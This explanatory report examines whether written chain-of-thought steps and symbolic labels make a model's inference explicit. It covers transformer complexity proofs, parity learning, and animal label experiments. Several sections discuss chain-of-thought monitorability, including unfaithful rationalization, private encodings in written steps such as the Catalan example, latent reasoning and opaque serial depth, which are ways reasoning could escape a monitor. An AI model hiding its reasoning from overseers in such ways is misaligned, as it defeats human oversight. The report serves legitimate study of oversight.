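# Do symbolic labels and written steps make a learning system's inference explicit?

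## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are neural networks that have learned to predict the next piece of a text. Many of them do better on arithmetic, logic and other multi-step problems when they write intermediate steps before the answer. This text is called a chain of thought (CoT). Because it reads like reasoning, it raises an older question about what symbols do in learning systems. Words and written steps might change what a system learns, carry part of its inference, or show a reader what the inference was, and establishing one of these does not settle the others.

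A model can answer 17 × 24 by writing 408 at once, or by writing 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and then 340 + 68 = 408. The answer is the same, but the network computes it differently.

### How a written number gets back into the network

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers, as Raschka explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. A small recent model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, has 22 layers. Each layer computes new vectors, called activations, from the ones below it. Each layer also includes a mechanism called attention, which lets the computation at one token use the vectors of earlier tokens. The top layer yields a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one and adds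 it to the input for the next run. Each complete run through the layers is called a forward pass.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the cycle in one line. Let S₀ be the user's input, M one forward pass and ⊕ the act of appending a token:

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

For simplicity, we treat every number as one token. To answer without written steps, the network has to get from "17 × 24 =" to 408 in a single application of M. If it uses the partial products 340 and 68, it has to compute them in lower layers and add them in a higher one. With written steps, one application produces 340 and a later one produces 68. The application that produces 408 then has both numbers in its input and can use all its layers to add them.

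The order of the layers matters because information in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, moves only up through the layers and, by attention, from earlier tokens to later ones. If the model computes 340 in layer 18, only the layers above it can use the number, at that token and at later ones. Once the model writes "340", the number enters again at the bottom and every layer can use it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formal measure of how long a computation can get before it has to do so.

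Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person alone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets completely every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. Anything that must survive a reset has to go on the board, perhaps in abbreviations that nobody else would understand, and much of the mental work in each interval never gets written down. This comparison is slightly too strict, because models store earlier computations in a key-value cache to avoid repeating them. Levy and colleagues are right that the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. But the cache lets an upper layer use, at a later token, what a lower layer computed at an earlier one, though it cannot pass results from upper layers down to lower ones. A model may therefore do part of the multiplication while it processes the question and use the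 result later without writing anything down.

Some designs do more computation without writing more tokens. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped transformer, sends the vectors through its 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers' worth of computation. Other experimental systems feed the final vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token, and can repeat this for many steps. Multi-step inference of this kind, done in activations or continuous vectors instead of words, is called latent reasoning. Press reports in September 2026 said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design. OpenAI has not confirmed this, though Raschka thinks it highly likely and quotes the company's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody has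 confirmed latent reasoning in any frontier model.

So the argument about the closed route still covers most of the models people use. But the amount of reasoning that fits into one pass is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing anything down as their basic skill at predicting text improves, and that some architecture changes have the same effect.

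### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues had language models write intermediate computations on what they called a scratchpad. The following year Jason Wei and colleagues found that a few worked examples in the prompt led models to write such steps, and Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got them with little more than an instruction to think step by step. Next came reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first results that convinced OpenAI came in mid-2023. The company released its first such model, o1, in late 2024. In May 2026 one of o1's successors solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in a single attempt.

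A model that follows a prompt writes the kind of worked solution that people write. A reasoning model does too, but its training has also rewarded it for correct final answers, which has changed the chain of thought in whatever ways made those answers more likely. Korbak and colleagues point out that this training treats the chain much as it treats activations, without directly checking its content. Results from 2022 or 2023 about prompted models may therefore not carry over to reasoning models, in either direction.

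### Symbols as descriptions of thought

*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023), written before there were reasoning models, proposes a general account of what symbols do. It defines a concept as an object, a collection of objects or an abstract idea that an intelligent agent can learn and represent, such as a particular hockey puck, birds or justice. A symbol is a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept, and can be a statue or a team mascot. This report uses the narrower word "label" for the words and tokens that stand for concepts. On this account, a brain or a network that receives the word "peach" encodes both the string of letters and what a peach is.

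They hypothesize that thought consists of patterns of neural activity, and that symbols characterize these patterns but are not the building blocks of thought. Symbols let an agent explain its processing to itself and others, and they constrain both its inference and its learning. For example, the existence of the word "fruit" is a hint to a learner that fruits are a category worth having, whereas no word exists for a random handful of goods from a hardware store.

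Silver and Mitchell draw part of their support from brain imaging. The brain activity that a concept evokes is very similar whether a person reads the English word, reads the Portuguese word or sees a picture. Recordings at millisecond resolution pick up the length of a written word 100 to 150 milliseconds after it appears, and that signal is gone by 300 milliseconds. The signal for the word's meaning builds up more slowly, until about 400 milliseconds, and persists. Silver and Mitchell infer that most reasoning presumably works on the concepts. But the people recorded were looking at words and pictures, not reasoning. The recordings are therefore good evidence that brains encode the symbol and the concept differently, but much weaker evidence about which of the two people reason with.

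Silver and Mitchell's own examples show that arithmetic is an awkward case for the slogan. To add three marbles to two, they suggest, a brain can merge its representations of the two small sets, recall that "2 + 3" goes with "5", or do both and compare. For 1,539 × 20, nobody can sense the quantities precisely, so a person can only manipulate the symbols. They place 27 × 39 in the slow, deliberate mode of thinking, which they describe as rewriting, in which (2+3)\*4 becomes 5\*4 and then 20. By that account, the written 340 and 68 in 17 × 24 are a large part of the thinking, not just a description of it. In closing, Silver and Mitchell make a milder claim than the slogan, denying only that symbols are the building blocks of *all* thought.

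The hypothesis combines several claims that need different evidence. An experimenter can test whether labels constrain learning by adding or removing them in training, as Silver did with a network that learned arithmetic from handwritten digits. Testing whether symbols constrain inference requires comparing how a trained system behaves with and without them. The claim about explanation is the weakest. Silver and Mitchell suggest that people explain a decision by replaying the steps that led to it, but they also report the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that the reasons people give when asked are often not what caused the action. A written chain of thought could likewise give reasons that didn't cause the system's answer.

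### Written, used, and meaning what it says

Inference is fully explicit when the intermediate results are written in the text, later steps use them, and they have their ordinary meaning. Inference is implicit when it runs in the activations and no intermediate result is written. Several mixed cases fall between the two, and computing 17 × 24 can illustrate them all.

| Text before "408" | What the network does | Written? | Used? | Means what it says? |
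|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | works out 340 and 68 in its activations and adds them there | no | yes | no text to judge |
| 340 + 68 | gets 408 in its activations as 17 × 25 − 17, and would answer 408 whatever the text | yes | no | no |
| 340 + 68 | gets 340, 68 and 408 in its activations, then writes down the first two | yes | no | yes |
| 350 + 78 | takes 10 off each number when it reads the text back, then adds | yes | yes | no |
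| 340 + 68 | reads the two numbers back and adds them | yes | yes | yes |

Three of the five rows contain identical text. A reader who sees only that text cannot tell whether it is explicit inference, an accurate report that played no part in producing the answer, or a tidy derivation unrelated to how the system reached the answer.

The private code in the fourth row follows an example by Levy and colleagues. They imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program builds each number from the earlier ones, so it needs only its written output to continue. A second program could do the same but add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. Its output would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work just as well. The example shows that such codes are possible, but not that language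 models use them. Korbak and colleagues think that by default current models do not, because training on human text leaves them with a strong tendency to use words as people do. Levy and colleagues allow that this may be so, but treat it as an open hypothesis.

Even in the fully explicit case, where the chain of thought is truthful and the model uses it, the text records only some of the steps and can leave out most of the work. The text 340 + 68 shows two results but not how the network got 340 from 17 × 20, which happened inside a forward pass. Levy and colleagues make the same point with a version of the Catalan program that computes two numbers at a time and writes down only the second.

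Different kinds of evidence bear on the three conditions. To find out whether a step is used, an experimenter changes or deletes it. If the answer then changes, it depends causally on the step. Suppose the experimenter alters 340 to 350 in the model's text and lets the model continue. An answer of 418 suggests that the model used 350 in the addition. Any other new answer would mean that the text affects the answer, though perhaps not through the arithmetic it states. An answer of 408 suggests that the text had no effect, unless the model noticed the error and corrected it, a possibility that makes such tests harder to interpret. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Weiyan Shi and co-authors, using similar interventions, found in 2025 that 30 to 60 percent of the thinking steps in leading open reasoning models had minimal causal impact on answers to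 mathematics questions.

Meaning is harder to determine. A hint test puts a clue in the prompt and, if the clue changes the model's answer, checks whether the model mentions it. This catches omissions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one kind of information from a network's activations. It might show that 340 was present before the model wrote it, or that 425 was. Researchers can also use probes to look for intermediate results when the model writes nothing. Proofs about transformers can establish that a network of a given depth cannot solve some problem in one pass, so the text must carry something the network needs. As Korbak and colleagues stress, this does not guarantee that a reader can understand what the text carries.

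Faithfulness is the common word for the match between written reasoning and the process that produced the answer. Each of these tests measures only part of it. Davies and Bearman, who are concerned with oversight of AI systems, list five conditions for monitoring a chain of thought: it exists and is necessary for complex reasoning, people can read it, it reflects the actual computation, the monitor catches harmful behavior, and reading the chain adds something to watching the model's actions. Under the third condition they include both after-the-fact rationalization, where the model doesn't use the text to reach its answer, and hidden codes, where the model does use the text but a reader misunderstands it. Both are failures for a monitor, but they are close to opposites for someone who wants to know what written symbols contribute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is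 Not Explainability*, accept that written rationales often raise performance but argue that they can still mislead. Both claims can hold if a model uses the text in a way that differs from what the text means to a reader.

### What written steps add

When a model writes 340 + 68 before 408 instead of writing only 408, more than one thing changes, and an improvement in accuracy could come from any of them.

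Writing out steps gives a network more computation, because every extra token brings another forward pass, whatever the token is. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed in 2024 that strings of dots, called filler tokens, could work in place of a readable chain of thought. The dots give the network more places to compute in parallel, but because they are all the same, they can't carry a result from the upper layers back to the lower ones. Levy and colleagues describe the gain from such tokens as slight, fixed and independent of content. A written intermediate result, such as 340, provides the extra computation and also carries that result back to the lower layers.

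Written steps can also add supervision, the information about right answers that a network gets in training. A network that trains on "17 × 24 = 408" has one target. If the example includes the partial products, the network has several targets, each the answer to an easier problem. It might do better afterwards because it received more and finer correction, and the same correction delivered another way might have worked equally well. Labels raise the same problem, because a network that must name each handwritten digit as well as the final result receives extra answers along with the symbols. This effect occurs only during training, so an experimenter who switches the written steps on and off after training varies only the computation and the words.

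The meanings of the words in a reasoning trace may or may not matter to the network. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers in Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. Kambhampati compares the traces to mumbling that jogs the memory, where related words may help but hardly any particular word is needed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view of his company's models, saying "the model is reasoning like a human would". The two are partly talking about different systems, since much of the critical evidence comes from small or open models. The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that this evidence may not hold for the newest models, whose workings are trade secrets.

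The simplest experiment compares a model's accuracy with and without its chain of thought. Removing the chain removes both the words and the extra forward passes used to generate them, so the comparison shows how much the chain helps but not why. To separate the causes, an experimenter has to hold something fixed. Replacing the original tokens with the same number of dots removes the content but keeps the extra passes. Training the model on false steps of the usual length and form tests whether the steps need to be true. Training it on correct steps in an invented vocabulary keeps the supervision while testing whether the steps need to be in English.

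## Proofs about what written steps let a transformer compute and learn

Once a model has written down an intermediate result, every layer can use it in the next forward pass. Some proofs about how much this adds concern what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, while others concern what it can learn from a reasonable amount of training. With ideal weights, a one-layer transformer can solve some problems in a single pass that training will hardly ever teach it to solve unless the examples include the intermediate steps.

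### The limits of a single pass

Theorists compare what transformers can compute with what circuits can compute. A circuit connects AND, OR, NOT and majority gates in one direction, from the input bits to an output bit. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is also the time it needs if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth for all input lengths and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³.

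A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in this class. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the usual proof, which translates the network into a circuit piece by piece. Each operation in a layer becomes a small circuit of fixed depth, and stacking these gives a circuit for the whole network. Attention needs the majority gates because it averages over all n tokens. A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper, because the number of layers stays the same. The proof assumes that each number inside the network has about log n bits, which is just enough to store a position in the text. If the number of bits is fixed as well, the transformer can compute only functions in AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. No AC0 circuit can tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

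TC0 is still a large class that includes adding up a long list of numbers and multiplying two numbers of any length, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. So these proofs don't imply that a model needs written steps to compute 17 × 24, or even to multiply two 100-digit numbers. If steps help with such problems, it is because of which solutions training finds, or because the particular network is too small.

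Keeping track of things that change is harder. Suppose five objects stand in a row, and a text describes a series of swaps between places in the row. A model that writes the order after each swap produces something like this:

| Places swapped | Order written |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 1 and 5 | A E B D C |

The model needs only the line above and the next swap to write each new line, so later lines are no harder to write than earlier ones.

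A model that answers in one pass can read all the swaps but has no current order to apply them to. But it can combine the swaps in pairs. The first two swaps amount to one rearrangement of the row, and so do the next two. A second round can merge those two rearrangements into one. Each round halves the list, so four swaps take two rounds, 1,000 take ten and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly as the list gets longer, but the number of layers stays fixed.

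A cleverer method needs only a fixed number of rounds for up to four objects. For five, David Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. If one transformer of fixed depth could handle five objects and any number of swaps, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it.

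Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training small transformers on random rearrangements of five objects. Those that had to answer directly were right about 20 percent of the time in most settings, which is chance when there are five possible answers. Those that trained on the order after each rearrangement solved the task. (To save computing time, the experimenters didn't let these models write freely. They supplied the correct steps and counted a success only if the model predicted every token of them, which if anything understates its accuracy.)

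A third condition tested whether the gain came from extra computation or extra supervision. The network had to predict the same intermediate orders, each at the matching place in the input, but never received them back as text. It got the same extra right answers in training as the network that wrote steps, but none of the extra passes. It too failed on the five objects, although shallow networks with this supervision did well up to moderate lengths on a running sum modulo 7, which is a TC0 problem. For the five objects, then, more informative training was not enough, and the gain came from putting results back into the input.

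A large model could in principle track five objects through any text that fits into its input without writing anything. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers inputs of every length, and real models only take inputs up to a limited length. Even if each round of merging took three layers, a model with 60 layers could do 20 rounds, enough for a million swaps. Training may not lead a model to this method, however, and in these experiments it did not.

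### What each number of steps adds

How much a transformer gains depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give bounds from both sides. Let t(n) be the number of tokens that the transformer may write for an input of length n, and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems it can then solve. Ignoring logarithmic factors,

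TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps. A Turing machine is the standard abstract model of a computer, with a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols as it moves along an unlimited tape. A transformer that writes t(n) tokens can therefore solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in t(n) steps, but none that would take the machine much more than t(n)² steps.

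To prove the first half, Merrill and Sabharwal have the transformer write a log of the machine's run. Each token records the symbol the machine wrote at one step, the direction it moved and its new state. The transformer has no tape, so it has to reconstruct the tape from the log. It adds up all the moves so far to find where the head is, looks for the most recent earlier step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote at that step. Because attention computes averages instead of sums, the same tape position comes out as a fraction over 50 at step 50 and a fraction over 80 at step 80. The proof rescales these fractions so that equal positions match exactly.

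The results for different numbers of steps form a hierarchy:

| Written steps for n input tokens | If n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | 10 | still only problems in TC0 |
| about n | 1,000 | every regular language, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| a polynomial in n | 1,000,000 for n² | with all polynomials allowed, exactly the class P |
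| no limit | no limit | anything a computer can compute |

A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading the input once from left to right. Tracking the order of the five objects is an example, with one state for each of the 120 possible orders. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. An intermediate case is finding out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way connections. A transformer probably cannot do this in one pass, but about n² written steps are enough.

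Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a logarithmic number of steps (the second row of the table) adds little at best, and said they knew of no reasoning problem for which it would help. Li and colleagues then proved that, for networks that store numbers with a fixed decimal point, it adds nothing beyond TC0. If the tokens are binary, ten of them can form only 1,024 different texts. A wide circuit can check all of these in parallel, find the one the transformer would have written, and take the answer from it. With 1,000 tokens there are 2^1000 possible texts, which is too many to check this way.

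Filler tokens don't help either, because a row of dots only lengthens the input, which makes the equivalent circuit wider but not deeper. Li and colleagues use this to explain an early experiment in which Jason Wei and colleagues prompted models to write dots in place of a chain of thought and found no improvement over answering directly.

The upper limits and the constructions are proved. But they show that written steps make a transformer strictly more powerful only if the classes reached with steps are larger than TC0. As of August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it was still open whether TC0 equals P. A strict gain in power is proved only for networks whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, because without steps these networks are confined to AC0, which is known to be smaller than the classes reached with steps.

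The networks in the proofs are also idealized. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks use attention that either ignores a token or gives it the same weight as every other token it attends to, and they need a slight change to the usual normalization. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result that transformers with ordinary, graded attention can also simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited steps. All of these theorems prove that suitable weights exist without showing that a trained model has them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much compute in practice.

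### How much can happen between two tokens

Circuit classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. To compare actual designs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the same idea into a number called opaque serial depth. They treat everything a model does in response to a prompt as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for every token it writes, and mark the points that a person could interpret, normally the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points that doesn't pass through another one. They define it on the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, so that it doesn't depend on what an engineer calls a layer.

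Each gate takes at most two numbers, so adding four numbers has depth two. The circuit adds two pairs at once and then adds the results. Any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, which nobody can find by searching through all possible circuits. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the bound ranges from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Even at the maximum text length the largest model accepts, only 340 of those 11,662 operations come from that length, and doubling it would add 20 more.

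This makes the argument about the closed route from upper to lower layers more precise. The depth between one token and the next hardly changes, however long a transformer's chain of thought is. The bound still allows a path of more than 11,000 operations, which could hold a great deal of reasoning if the model learned to use it. In practice, many of those operations add up long lists of numbers.

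Recurrence changes the figures by an amount that depends on what the network feeds back and how. In a classic recurrent network, each token's vector feeds into the computation for the next token, so the opaque path gets longer with every token the network reads. With latent reasoning, the depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of silent steps. If a model saves activations in a permanent memory and reads them back later, the depth has no limit.

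In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a more specific version of the measure, with a formula for ordinary transformers. The depth is roughly the number of layers times (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17), where D is the length of the vectors and T is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Looping through its layers twice would raise this to 9,840, and 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would raise it to 4.92 million. Among open models that use an ordinary chain of thought, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000.

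Some designs look recurrent but add only moderately to the depth of the computation, because each step doesn't really have to wait for the one before. Mamba, an alternative to attention, passes a hidden vector from token to token. But its output can also be computed in parallel, in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens, much as a list of swaps can be merged in pairs.

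The measure depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the user and acknowledge that it takes judgment. Redwood counts a token as interpretable if the model first learned its meaning from text or other material that people can understand, and nobody has since altered the model to treat it as another kind of data. Under this rule, a chain of thought that reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish still counts as interpretable. Redwood accepts this so that a company can work out the figure before training starts. A low figure therefore means that a model can do only a limited amount between tokens, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the tokens.

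### Learning to find a hidden subset

In the proofs so far, the network's weights are given. A second group of proofs is about how a network could learn them, and most of these use a problem called parity. The input is a string of n bits, and the answer depends only on a fixed set of k positions, which the learner isn't told. The answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

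Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, prove that a one-layer transformer can compute such a function in a single pass. Circuit depth is therefore not a limit here, so any difference that written steps make must be in learning.

With 20 bits and a hidden subset of six, there are 38,760 possible subsets. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes the weights a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error. This works well when a nearly right guess does better than an entirely wrong one. In parity, a rule that uses only five of the six correct positions gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, and so does a rule that uses six wrong positions, so the learner can't tell from the error that it is getting closer.

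The learner has less to search if each example also shows the running parity. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the input is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the hidden positions are the first, second and fourth. The steps start with the first bit, 0. Adding the second bit, 1, gives 1, and adding the fourth, also 1, gives the answer, 0. Each step adds only one input bit, so with 20 bits and a subset of six, the learner has to check at most 20 candidates at each of six steps, or 120 in all.

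This argument depends on both training the network to predict the running parities and feeding the earlier ones back as input. If it didn't receive the earlier ones, the third would again be a parity of three unknown bits.

The difficulty of learning without steps depends on how the system learns. Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that if the examples contain no errors, each one is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving such equations, finds the subset quickly. It needs about as many examples as there are bits, and the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of bits. They also cite a proof that a neural network trained on individual examples could in principle carry out an equally efficient method. Their own proof applies to a learner that sees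 only gradients averaged over all the examples, with small errors that an adversary may choose, and can't compare one example with another. Given exponentially many examples, such a learner cannot do better than guessing within any polynomial number of updates. With fewer examples, the proof rules out success only within a specific number of updates.

When each example includes the correct intermediate parities, the transformer learns the whole function in a single update, from somewhat more than n² examples. But its output layer can already compute the parity of two bits before training, so it only has to learn which bits to attend to.

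In experiments on computing the parity of a subset of 32 bits out of 64, a model trained only on the answers learned nothing, while one also given the correct steps solved the problem. A third model generated its own steps during training, which were then compared with the correct ones. Its steps improved, but its answers never got better than chance, because a mistake in an early parity ruins all the later ones. This method worked only with a filter that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

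Wen and colleagues count training examples instead of updates. They consider a network that has too little memory to store many examples and goes through its training data only a fixed number of times. The number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the size of the hidden subset when it trains without steps, but almost in proportion to the length of the input when it trains with them. Experiments with standard transformers showed the same pattern. For inputs of 100 bits, training without steps reached the limit of ten million examples once the subset had four positions, while networks trained with steps learned subsets of every size up to 100, using a number of examples that rose roughly in proportion to subset size.

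The restriction on repeated passes matters. For 20 bits and a subset of six, Wen and colleagues also trained networks without steps on the same 10,000 examples up to 1,000 times. Nearly all the network sizes they tried reached perfect accuracy, even though the training set covered only about one percent of the possible inputs. With steps, five passes were enough. So at this size, networks could learn the function without steps, but needed up to 200 times as many passes. However, a network that learned the function from 50,000 repeated examples failed to learn it from a million.

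The trained networks also show how the steps helped. In networks that learned with steps, attention at each written parity settled almost entirely on the one hidden position that the step added, so the subset could be read from the attention weights. Attention also narrowed in networks that learned without steps, but slowly, over a long period when the error hardly fell. The error dropped once attention had narrowed.

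Yu Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that gradient descent can teach a transformer of fixed depth to track a changing state with written steps, as in the task with the five objects. They also proved that what it learns carries over to longer series than those in its training data. How much longer depends on the algebra of the task. If a model can handle only slightly longer series, it can extend that limit by training on its own solutions to longer and longer problems.

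### What the steps in an example are worth

Parity is an extreme case, and people who collect worked solutions would like to know what these are worth in general. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, define a measure of this. Take the correct rule h* and some other rule h, each of which produces both steps and an answer for every input. The CoT information between them is

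I(h*, h) = −log P(h and h* give the same steps and the same answer)

where P is the probability over random inputs. If the two rules nearly always look alike, this number is close to zero, and it takes many examples to tell them apart. Now consider all the rules whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, and take the one with the lowest CoT information. Call its value I(ε). A learner that picks any rule consistent with the examples it has seen will then, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an error of no more than ε after

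m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples, where |H| is the number of possible rules. With answers alone, the standard result has ε in place of I(ε).

Suppose ε is 0.001 and every wrong rule gives a wrong answer on at least one input in 1,000, but its steps differ from the correct rule's on half of all inputs. A learner that sees only answers has to wait for one of the rare inputs that expose the error. If it also sees the steps, I(ε) is −log ½, or about 0.69, so it needs roughly 700 times fewer examples. The benefit ranges from none, when the steps are unrelated to the answer, to learning from a single example, when they reveal the entire rule.

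The measure shows no gain for the hidden subset of six, because two different subsets already disagree on half of all inputs, and two chains that differ only in the last position disagree no more often than that. A learner with unlimited computing time could find the subset from around 20 examples, with or without steps. In parity, the steps make the search feasible for a learner with limited time or memory, whereas in the example with the rare error, they supply information that the answers lack.

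The formula also assumes that some rule available to the learner fits both the steps and the answers. Training on steps never hurts when this assumption holds, but it can when the assumption fails. Altabaa and colleagues describe a learner that could match all the answers but none of the steps. If it trains on both, every rule fits equally badly and it learns nothing, though it would have learned the task from the answers alone.

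Correct steps can still be useless to a learner. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) consider several teachers who always reach the same right answers but work in different styles, and assume that learning from any one teacher is easy. In one case there are two teachers, each question comes with a solution from only one of them, and the learner knows which. The learner can learn to imitate each teacher on the questions that teacher handled, but it doesn't know which imitation to trust on a new question. If the rule that assigns questions to teachers is hard to learn, the whole task can be as hard as breaking a cipher, and the learner may do no better than guessing.

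This conclusion depends on one of two unproved assumptions from cryptography, either that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers or that a simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists. It is also a worst-case result. The learner could give both imitations' answers, and one would usually be right. Joshi and colleagues also show that a small set of solutions in a single style can be enough where a huge mixture is not, and that a learner can again learn efficiently if it can choose which teacher to ask.

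Real training sets mix solution styles. MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems, combines 13 sources, and similar questions come with a prose solution from one source and a short program from another. A learner can easily predict a new step only if the steps before it follow a convention it has learned.

### When the training data link only neighbors

In all these results the training examples contain complete chains. Language models learn mostly from text that wasn't written as worked solutions, yet steps still help them. In 2023, Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman proposed an explanation based on the fact that people write about things that are close to each other in some way, so distant facts rarely appear together in a model's training text.

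Some of a model's training texts might mention a town along with its river, and others the river along with the sea it flows into, but none the town and the sea together. If asked directly which sea the town's water ends up in, the model will tend to name whichever sea is common in its training data. If it writes down the river first, both links it needs, from town to river and from river to sea, appear in that data.

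Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain of variables, each of which influences the next, and a learner that sees only adjacent pairs. Going through the variables in between gives a less biased estimate than guessing directly. They then trained transformers on texts sampled from larger networks, with each text showing only some of the variables. Writing intermediate variables improved the estimates only when the texts grouped variables that influenced each other. In that case, training on these partial texts and writing out the steps also took much less data than training on texts that showed every variable at once.

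In this account, a written step helps because of what the model has learned about that word. The river's name leads the model to the sea because the two have appeared together in training. The Turing machine simulation doesn't depend on such learned associations between its tokens.

### What the tokens have to be

The chains of thought in these proofs do not read like explanations. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the transformer writes a log of a machine's steps. In the main construction of Li and colleagues, it evaluates a circuit one gate at a time and writes each gate's output, so the chain is a string of zeros and ones. The string doesn't show which gate each digit belongs to, because that information is in the network's weights, so a reader would need the circuit diagram to follow it.

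The results about computing power cannot depend on the choice of words. Any transformer that solves a problem with written steps could write "left" for "right" and "right" for "left" throughout its intermediate text. Swapping the two words' entries in the tables that turn tokens into vectors, and vectors back into tokens, would leave the rest of the computation unchanged. The answers would be just as good, even though the text would now be false. The same holds for learning from scratch, provided that the swap is consistent throughout the training data. If a model already knows English, its training data favors using words in their ordinary sense, but the theorems don't require this.

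A transformer's intermediate steps can be continuous vectors instead of written tokens. In 2025 Hanlin Zhu and colleagues studied transformers that feed such a vector back in as the next input. They proved that a two-layer transformer of this kind can decide whether one point in a network is reachable from another, in a number of steps equal to the network's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected points. One vector can represent many possible routes at once, whereas a written token can represent only one. The best known result for written steps requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points, so having to write the steps in words may be a disadvantage for this problem.

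The proofs also don't require the text to report accurately what the network did. When a problem is too deep for a single pass, they show only that the text carried something the later passes needed. They don't show even this for a problem that fits into one pass, such as 17 × 24.

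## Experiments that teach labels to people, animals and neural networks

The proofs do not specify which words the written steps use. Silver and Mitchell hypothesize that labels have more influence, affecting both what a learner learns and how it reasons. In many experiments on this question, the label is absent during the test, so any benefit must come from a change in the learner.

### Tokens for "same" and "different"

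Relational matching, a common test of abstract thinking in animals, starts with a pair of shapes, such as two circles. The animal then chooses between a pair of squares and a star next to a cross. Neither choice contains a circle, so looking for a familiar shape doesn't help. The animal has to notice that the two circles are the same, that the two squares are too, and that the pairs therefore match. If the first pair is a circle and a triangle, the star and the cross are the right choice.

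Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, gave this test to four chimpanzees. One of them, Sarah, had learned an artificial language and had solved analogies before. The other three had no language training, but they had used arbitrary tokens that stood for numbers and for relations such as "same" and "different". The experimenters rewarded every choice, right or wrong, so that the test could not teach the animals what to do. The three matched the relations as well as Sarah did, although only language-trained chimpanzees had passed before. Thompson and colleagues concluded that success depended on experience with tokens rather than on language training.

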